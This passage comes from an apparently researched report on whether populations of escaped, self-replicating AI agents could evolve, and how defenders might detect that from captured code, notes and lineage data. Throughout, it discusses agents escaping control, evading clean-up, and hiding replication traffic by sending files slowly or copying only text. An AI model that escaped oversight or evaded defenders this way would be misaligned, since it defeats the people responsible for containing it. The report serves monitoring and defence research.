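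Müller and colleagues stress this danger. According to the institute's announcement, any attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for escape from that control, unless the control is perfect. Bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics in this way. Boudry agrees, and expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, as with computer viruses. But people write computer viruses, so their history is weak evidence of how fast an arms race would move against agents that could evolve new defences themselves.

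Strong but imperfect control favours evasion more than weak control does, but it also leaves fewer agents in which evasion could arise. Suppose that none of 1,000 agents can evade defenders at first, and that one new copy in 10,000 gains the ability. If control cuts the population by 90% each generation, only about 111 more copies appear before the population dies out, and the chance that any of them can evade defenders is about 1%. If control halves the population each generation, about 1,000 more copies appear and the chance is nearly 10%. If control keeps the population at 1,000, the chance reaches 50% in seven generations.

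Long experience in farming suggests that containing pests, rather than trying to eradicate them, can delay resistance and keep a pesticide useful for longer. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* finds that containment could also benefit patients in some situations, but that in others, even when standard treatment fails, it fails later than containment would. Containment helps when the pests or cells that a treatment could kill compete with the resistant ones and hold them back.

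Among escaped agents, the ones defenders could catch would hold back the ones that evaded them only if machines were scarce. While most machines were unoccupied, leaving a catchable agent running would not slow the evasive ones, and it would give evasion another chance to arise. Early on, then, defenders would have good reason to remove as many agents as possible.

### New models

Developers may improve agents faster than selection could. The success rate of Anthropic's models on Palisade's task rose from 6% to 81% within twelve months, which is equivalent to about 27 successive improvements of 10% each. If each improvement took nine months to spread by selection, and they spread one after another, the same rise would take about 20 years.

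Escaped agents could not simply download Anthropic's models, but they could download open-weight models better than their own. If small models catch up with GLM-5.2 on Zhou and Freeman's tests as soon as the two expect, they will do so in less time than a 10% advantage would take to spread through 1,000 agents. A population that kept switching to new models would therefore change mostly because of developers' work.

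Selection could still favour agents that switched quickly and whose harnesses worked well with new models. But a harness that had evolved around one model's weaknesses might be useless with the next model. If new models arrived every few months, improvements that needed nine months to spread might often become obsolete before they had done so. A population on old household devices would face less disruption, because few new models would fit on them.

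### Where the population could end up

A population of a few hundred improvising copies would most likely go extinct early. Their copying attempts would often fail, and one clean-up campaign could reach most of them. Agents that relied on a company's model could all stop the day the company closed their accounts.

If rogue agents survived and packaged their set-ups, the population might stop changing. Such a population could be very large and do a lot of damage, but once defenders found a reliable way to remove one member, the same method would work on all the others. Any surviving agents that could still edit their files might start to change again under that pressure.

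Central control would require one agent to keep authority over its copies as their numbers grew. Copies with the same goals might accept this, and the controlling agent could detect and remove those that did not. Central control would then de-Darwinize the copies, and any remaining natural selection would act slowly on whole fleets of them.

Independent agents could improve by design without central control, through their own reasoning, shared notes and new models released by developers. They might become more capable every month while selection explained little of the improvement. This seems more likely than paradigm status for agents able to escape and survive in the next few years, because models are improving quickly and selection among a few thousand agents is slow.

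Paradigm status requires the most conditions at once: accurate inheritance with continuing variation, separate lines of descent, scarce machines, and clean-up that some agents survive. The agents themselves would also have to miss improvements that selection could produce.

A neglected part of the internet, such as old devices that nobody updates, might meet these conditions for years. But agents there might also keep their machines for a long time, which would slow selection. With 30-day generations, ten successive takeovers, each by a variant with a 10% advantage, would take more than a century.

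## Warning signs that a population is becoming more Darwinian

An evolving population of rogue agents could look much the same from outside as one that has stopped evolving or one that a central copy controls, because all three would show up as infected machines and unusual traffic. To tell them apart, investigators would need captured copies, meaning the files an agent leaves on a machine, and a record of when and where each copy was found and, if possible, which machine sent it.

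Nobody has seen any of the signs below in a population of rogue agents. The methods for detecting them come from biology and from research on human-written malware.

### Signs for each measure

| Measure | Sign | What to measure | Change that would count | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (H) | A few harness versions replace many improvised ones | Different harnesses per 100 captured copies | The number falls, and copies match their parents file by file | Agents downloaded the same public package |
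| Fidelity (H) | Notes persist across several generations | Lines that a copy shares with its great-grandparent | Distinctive lines survive three or more rounds of copying | Agents with the same weights wrote the same thing independently |
| Fidelity (H) | Offspring resemble their parents in how fast they spread | Working copies made by parents and by their offspring | Fast parents have fast offspring, even on different networks | Both live on a network full of weakly protected machines |
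| Variation (V) | New inherited differences keep appearing | Edits that an agent's descendants still carry | The supply continues after copying has become standardized | People keep releasing new versions |
| Lines of descent | Family trees fit the captured copies well | How closely the differences match a single branching tree | Trees built from code and from notes agree | People copied and edited the files |
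| Reproductive competition (α) | One variant displaces another | Numbers of each variant on a fixed set of machines | One rises as the other falls, in several separate networks | Defenders removed one variant |
| Continuity (C) | Small edits have small effects | Success rates in a laboratory after random small edits | Fewer edits are fatal, and more change the rate slightly | The test machines forgive errors that real ones would not |
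| Intrinsic dependence (S) | Success depends less on the machine reached | How much of the difference in copy numbers the network and device explain | Their share falls and the harness's share rises | The remaining machines have become more alike |
| Several at once | Traits help copying but serve no task | Features that raise the number of copies and are useless for the agent's original job | They become common in separate lines | A developer, a criminal or the model's training put them there |

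Several of the innocent explanations describe things that ordinary malware has already done. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* reports that Mirai killed competing infections on the devices it entered, including other versions of Mirai, so one variant could displace another even though people had written both. Conflicting instructions can have a similar effect, as when copies of the same Claude model attacked one another in the experiment that SecurityWeek describes.

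Even a botnet that spreads from device to device may depend on people. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* (Griffioen) used 7,500 decoy devices to study 300 million attempted break-ins by Mirai and its relatives. These botnets would have died out if their operators had not kept restarting them. Before any sign in the table counts as evidence about rogue agents, investigators would have to show that the agents themselves produce enough new copies to replace those that stop.

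### Comparing code and notes

The first step in the comparison is to remove anything the agents did not write. Two harnesses may share thousands of lines only because both include the same public framework. In *The Tangled Genealogy of IoT Malware*, Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues faced this problem with 93,652 malicious programs for household and other small devices, which the scanning service VirusTotal received between 2015 and 2018. About 94% of the programs had standard library code built in, which would have made unrelated programs look closely related. The researchers used the names of known library functions to find this code and exclude it.

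They then compared the remaining code function by function. Their software gave each pair of functions a similarity score from 0 to 1, and they used the number of pairs scoring above 0.5 to measure how closely two programs were related. Comparing every program with every other would have taken too long, so the software compared each new program with only about 244 others, chosen by following links between programs already found to be similar.

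Investigators could apply the same process to notes, using sentences instead of functions. Shared mistakes would be especially informative. Scholars use them to work out which medieval manuscript a scribe copied, because two scribes can easily get a word right independently but seldom make the same odd error. Agents with identical weights are more likely than scribes to make the same mistake independently, so investigators could have fresh agents with those weights write notes about the same device and count how often the mistake appears.

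The kind of material two copies share also helps distinguish descent from horizontal exchange. Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering (2026), in *MalTree*, looked for 37 of Mirai's functions in related botnets. MooBot had 14 of them, including the complete set for launching attacks, and its own new attack methods built on that set. Amalan and colleagues take this as a sign that MooBot began as a copy of Mirai's source code. Bashlite shared only functions for scanning the internet and killing other programs, which fits the documented history of Mirai's programmers borrowing this part from Bashlite.

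A language model can also rewrite a script so thoroughly that few lines match the original. *Tracking the IoT botnets bloodline* (2025) describes a method that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that similar functions get similar lists, and combines this with language models. Such a method might recognize a rewritten copy, but it might also group together scripts that two agents wrote independently for the same job, which would make the check with fresh agents more important.

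### Building a family tree

Once investigators have counted the differences between copies, they can look for the tree that best explains them. Four copies are enough to show how this works. Suppose that A and B differ in 5 lines, C and D in 6, A and C in 10, A and D in 12, B and C in 11, and B and D in 13. There are three ways to divide the four copies into pairs:

| Pairs | Differences if every line comes from a parent | Differences after C takes a file from B |
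|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 5 + 6 = 11 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| A with C, B with D | 10 + 13 = 23 | 9 + 13 = 22 |
| A with D, B with C | 12 + 11 = 23 | 12 + 8 = 20 |

The smallest total identifies the closest relatives, here A with B and C with D. The two larger totals must be equal if the copies descend from one another without exchange and no change occurs twice or reverses an earlier one. Each larger total includes every change on the branch joining the two pairs twice, so that branch has six changes, half the gap between 11 and 23.

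In the last column, C has replaced three of its lines with B's versions. The same pairs still have the smallest total, but the two larger totals are now 22 and 20. Investigators could repeat this test on many groups of four and record the difference between the two larger totals. If that difference shrank steadily over time, it would suggest that agents were inheriting more from their parents and taking less from one another.

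This test matters because tree-building software returns a tree even when no real family tree exists. Amalan and colleagues built a tree from 103,883 malicious programs in 538 families, using 1,000 numbers to describe each program's code, behaviour and memory contents. Their best method, neighbour-joining, repeatedly links two programs that are close to each other and far from everything else. It connected every family to the rest, including three that it placed near Mirai although they shared none of Mirai's distinctive functions.

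The method still recovered a good deal of real history. Differences alone do not show where a tree begins, so Amalan and colleagues used the program with the earliest submission date as the root. For pairs of programs that shared an immediate ancestor in the tree, they predicted that the one that had changed less was older. The prediction matched the years in which VirusTotal first received the programs in 87% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they put the root at the midpoint of the longest path instead, the figure fell to 63%.

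The tree is less reliable about which family came from which. It shows Bashlite as a descendant of Mirai and treats Gafgyt as a separate family, but Antonakakis and colleagues report that Bashlite is older than Mirai and is also called Gafgyt. In *Towards Automatic Software Lineage Inference*, Jang, Woo and Brumley had known histories to check their results against, and their method averaged over 84% accuracy for ordinary software and over 72% for malware.

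A tree that fits well is evidence of descent. It does not show that the programs copied themselves or that selection favoured any of them, because people wrote and edited all the programs in these trees.

### Regressing offspring on parents

Selection only works if offspring inherit whatever made their parents successful. Biologists often test for this by plotting a trait in parents against the same trait in their offspring and fitting a straight line. The method requires known parent-offspring pairs, which investigators might identify from a family tree, server logs or records of which machine sent the files.

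The trait here is the number of working copies an agent makes in its first 20 days. If parents that made one, two and three copies had offspring that averaged 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0 copies respectively, a line plotting offspring's copies against parents' copies would have a slope of 0.3. A slope of 0 would mean that the offspring of fast parents were no faster on average than the offspring of slow ones, and a slope of 1 would mean that the offspring differed by as much as their parents did.

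The slope also predicts how much selection will change the next generation. The parents averaged two copies, but half of the offspring come from parents that made three and only a sixth from parents that made one, so the average offspring has a parent that made 2.33. Multiplying the excess of 0.33 by the slope of 0.3 gives the predicted rise in the average from selection, 0.1 copies per generation. This is the breeder's equation, which farmers use to predict how a herd will change when they choose which animals breed. Like the first term of the Price equation, it leaves out anything a parent learns and passes on.

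Location alone could produce the whole slope, since a copy often starts on its parent's network. Investigators could subtract each network's average from the counts before fitting the line. If the slope then fell from 0.3 to 0.1, shared surroundings would account for two-thirds of the apparent inheritance, and the predicted gain would shrink to 0.03 copies per generation. Investigators could also repeatedly reassign the offspring at random among parents on the same network to see how often chance produces as steep a slope.

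It would be better to test parents and offspring on identical machines in an isolated laboratory, much as botanists grow plants from different places in one garden. Repeated trials would also reduce the effect of luck, which mostly determines how many copies one agent makes. Luck flattens the slope relating offspring's copy counts to their parents' and can hide real inheritance. Laboratory trials could also include agents that made no copies in the wild, which are missing from the original plot because they have no offspring to compare.

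### What drift alone would produce

Some lines grow and others disappear even when no agent is better than any other, so investigators would have to compare what they saw with a population that had only luck. The comparison has four steps:

1. Estimate the number of agents, the length of a generation and how unevenly agents reproduce.
2. Simulate a population with those numbers in which the harness has no effect on copying.
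3. Take as many copies from the simulation as investigators captured, and measure the share of the largest families.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often luck produces a change as large as the real one.

Pilgrim and colleagues started each run of their simulated market with 20 founders, so each founder's line began with 5% of the population. After 25 rounds without selection, the largest line had grown to 32% on average, compared with 47% in the market that fined agents for wrong answers and 93% in the one that charged for tokens. In a population that small, one line's growth from 5% to a third would not be a sign of selection.

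Investigators can easily overlook how unevenly agents reproduce. If a few agents had landed on very large networks by chance, but investigators assumed that all agents had similar luck, their simulation would have too little drift and the effects of luck would look like selection.

### From 55 harnesses to four families

Suppose investigators capture 60 copies in the first month and find 55 different harnesses. In the third month they capture another 60, and 54 of them belong to four families. Copying has evidently become more uniform, but the cause could be selection, many copies downloading the same harness, or a few founders that spread by chance.

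Selection could have done this only if the four families had a large advantage. If the population stays at 1,000 agents, a generation takes two days, and each family began with one agent, the four families have to grow from 0.4% to 90% of the population in 30 generations. To do that, their members must leave about 29% more copies than other agents do. If the older harnesses succeed in 40% of laboratory trials, the new ones should succeed in about 52%, a difference that would take around 270 trials of each kind to detect reliably. If the new harnesses succeeded in only 42% of trials, their advantage would be 5%, and selection would have brought the four families to less than 2% of the population.

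A shared download could bring about the same change in a day, without any agent copying itself. Someone might post four good packages on a public site, and 900 agents might each replace their harness with one of them. Something similar happened after Mirai's source code was released on 30 September 2016 and competing operators began to produce their own versions. Cozzi and colleagues found that about half of the programs they studied matched publicly available source code at least in part, but only 740 matched it completely. People had edited the other matching programs, so a shared download can also produce families whose members differ in small ways, as real descendants do.

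An agent's descendants could multiply quickly because the agent was lucky, even if its harness was no better than others'. For example, four agents might each find a company network with 225 weakly protected machines. Their descendants could fill these networks in about eight doublings, or 16 days, while other agents struggled to find machines to spread to. Griffioen's results suggest this is plausible, since particular strains of Mirai were closely tied to particular networks.

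Ordinary drift is a poor explanation if there are 1,000 agents. If all agents have similar luck in copying themselves, the 60 copies from the third month should descend from about 32 agents of the first month. But if only one agent in ten copies itself in each generation, for reasons unrelated to its harness, the number falls to about six. It would be about four in a population of only 60 agents, even if all of them had similar luck. Investigators who did not know the population size therefore could not use the harness counts alone to rule out luck.

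These further data would separate the explanations:

| Further data | Selection | Common download | Lucky founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that have run since the first month | They keep their old harnesses, and their lines shrink | Many have switched to a new harness | They keep their old harnesses |
| Notes within one family | They trace back to the same founder as the harness | They come from many older lines | They trace back to the same founder as the harness |
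| Where the families are | The same families grow on many unconnected networks | They appear in many places soon after a release | Each is mostly on one or two large networks |
| Trials on identical machines | The new harnesses make more working copies | The new harnesses may be better or worse | The new harnesses are no better than the old ones |
| The next two months | The families also take over new networks | The families change when a new package comes out | Growth stops when the large networks are full |

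The agents that have run since the first month would be the most useful, because they show directly whether a harness spread by reproduction or by replacement inside existing agents. Laboratory trials would then distinguish selection from luck. Both kinds of data would be hard to collect. The explanations can also combine. For example, 100 agents might download a package, which then spreads further because those agents leave more copies than others. Investigators would then have to estimate how much each process contributed.

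### Which signs come first and which prove most

The table lists the signs roughly in the order they could appear if a generation takes a few days. They would take proportionally longer to appear in populations with longer generations.

| Sign | Earliest likely appearance | How much it proves by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Small edits have small effects | As soon as a laboratory has a captured copy | Little: gradual improvement is possible, but may not be happening |
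| Notes persist across generations | One to two weeks | Some: text passes down, but may not affect copying |
| A few harness versions replace many | Several weeks | Little: downloads and luck do the same |
| Family trees fit well | One to two months, with dozens of captured copies | Strong evidence of descent, none of selection |
| Offspring resemble parents in how fast they spread | One to two months, with many known pairs | Strong evidence that success is inherited, if the trials use identical machines |
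| New inherited differences keep appearing | Two months or more | Some: the population has not frozen |
| Success depends less on the machine reached | Several months | Some: selection has more to act on |
| One variant displaces another | When suitable machines run short | Strong evidence of selection, if it recurs on separate networks and exceeds drift |
| Traits help copying but serve no task | Many months or years | Very strong, if nobody designed the traits and they took several steps to build |

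The earliest signs are mostly weak, so an early warning would carry a substantial risk of being wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to start collecting known pairs of parents and offspring when a few harnesses replace many. The parent–offspring slope is the earliest sign that bears directly on whether selection could work, and it does not depend on a shortage of machines.

The last sign needs the most caution. Agents on several networks might begin to reinstall themselves after removal, even though this did nothing for their original tasks, without selection having produced the behavior. The ability could have been built in, as it was by the manufacturer of the television boxes in the XCPE botnet, or a language model could have produced it unprompted. The trait would be good evidence of selection only if captured copies preserved the intermediate steps and each step had spread because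 the agents carrying it left more copies.

### Who could see the signs

Internet providers might be the first to notice a population of agents that copied their own weights to new devices. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that such agents would produce recognizable traffic, because newly infected devices would receive files of several gigabytes and machines that normally have no contact would start communicating.

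Agents could hide the traffic by sending files slowly. Sending a five-gigabyte model over 30 days would take only about 15 kilobits per second, far less than a video call, but each generation would take at least a month. Providers would be more likely to miss an agent that copies only its text files. They would also miss copying between devices within a home, and encryption would usually prevent them from reading an agent's code or notes. They could help identify parents by recording which machine contacted which, but could not tell what the offspring had inherited.

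Decoy machines, or honeypots, can capture the files themselves. Antonakakis and colleagues ran decoys that logged about 80,000 connection attempts in four months and collected 141 different Mirai programs. For safety, they blocked the captured malware from contacting other machines, so they couldn't see whether a program produced offspring. Decoys also give a biased sample, because they attract agents that attack anything they find, while a cautious agent might recognize a decoy and leave.

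Counting infections by internet address can greatly overstate a population's size. Antonakakis and colleagues monitored 4.7 million internet addresses for signs of the Mirai botnet. A quirk in how Mirai searched for victims let them recognize its messages, which arrived from 55.4 million different addresses over seven months. Yet the botnet never had more than about 600,000 infected devices at once. Internet providers regularly give devices new addresses, so the same device could be counted many times. Treating each address as a separate agent would therefore give a badly wrong population size and distort the comparison with drift, which depends on that size.

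The same researchers told rival Mirai botnets apart by the servers that sent them commands. They found 67 server names, which fell into 33 groups. A population of independent agents would have no command servers, so investigators would have to rely on the contents of captured copies.

Hosting firms could see which account rented a server, who paid for it and which existing server set it up. That would be excellent evidence of parentage, and a firm could also preserve the whole disk. But each firm would have no information about copies on hacked household devices or on other firms' servers.

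Developers that run models for customers would be best placed to spot agents that copy only their text, since each request to the model might include the agent's prompt and notes. TechRadar mentions replicators that would use stolen credentials to access models this way. A developer might notice the same notes arriving from many accounts, but it would lose track of an agent that switched to another company's model, and it couldn't see agents that ran open-weight models on their own machines.

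Incident investigators can get the fullest records, as METR and Redwood Research did after the attack on Hugging Face, but they arrive late and see only one incident. Comparing populations over several months would take cooperation between organizations that hold different records. Such cooperation can work, as when Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed and disrupted XCPE with Japan's National Police Agency and five companies, including the network operator Lumen. However, they were all looking for a central operator whose servers they could shut down, so they did not need to work out which machine had descended from which.

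### What evaluations and rules track

Existing evaluations measure whether agents can replicate. RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of tests, comes closest to measuring descent with its "Recursive Replication" task. As Black and colleagues describe it, an agent has to deploy a copy of itself on a network, and the test then checks whether that copy can do the same. The task covers two generations, but it checks whether the copy works, not whether it inherits any difference that affects its success.

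With a small change, researchers could use the task to test inheritance. They could start half of the agents with one installation script and half with another, let each line copy itself for several generations, and record which script each line's last copies used and how many of those copies there were. Zhou and Freeman's experiment with notes already tests part of this. NDTV quotes them as saying that agents are becoming better at individual steps of replication and at "passing on their adaptations to future copies of themselves". But the experiment did not test whether lines that improved more left more copies.

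METR studied the wider threat in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to an AI-written summary in PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities probably could not shut down stealthy groups of rogue agents. It still gave low priority to a separate evaluation threshold for this threat and focused on general autonomy and the ability to adapt. Those abilities would matter to an escaped population, but testing one agent cannot show whether differences between agents are inherited.

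AI companies may have moved away from treating replication as a separate concern in their policies. The website Live in the Future reports that Anthropic removed autonomous replication from its highest safety thresholds and that OpenAI reclassified it as a research topic, during the same twelve months that success on Palisade's task rose sharply. This is a secondary account with a strong point of view, so it is not enough to establish what either policy currently requires. Even a strict threshold for replication would normally apply before a model's release, whereas the signs in this section would appear only after agents had begun to spread.

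The EU's AI Act mentions models that copy themselves in a recital on systemic risks, but recitals only explain a law's purpose and create no duties by themselves. This one doesn't mention inheritance or evolution. Britain's ban on default passwords for connected devices, which Zhou and Freeman also cite, would leave a replicator with fewer easy targets, but it doesn't require anyone to look for replicators.

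As of October 2026, no known evaluation, company policy or law tracks inheritance or descent among rogue agents. Much of the record-keeping would be easy, because a harness and its notes take up little space. If incident reports included these files, the time of capture and the machine that sent them, investigators could begin to build family trees from the first few dozen copies. Without such records, defenders who deleted every copy they found would also delete most of the evidence about how the population was changing.
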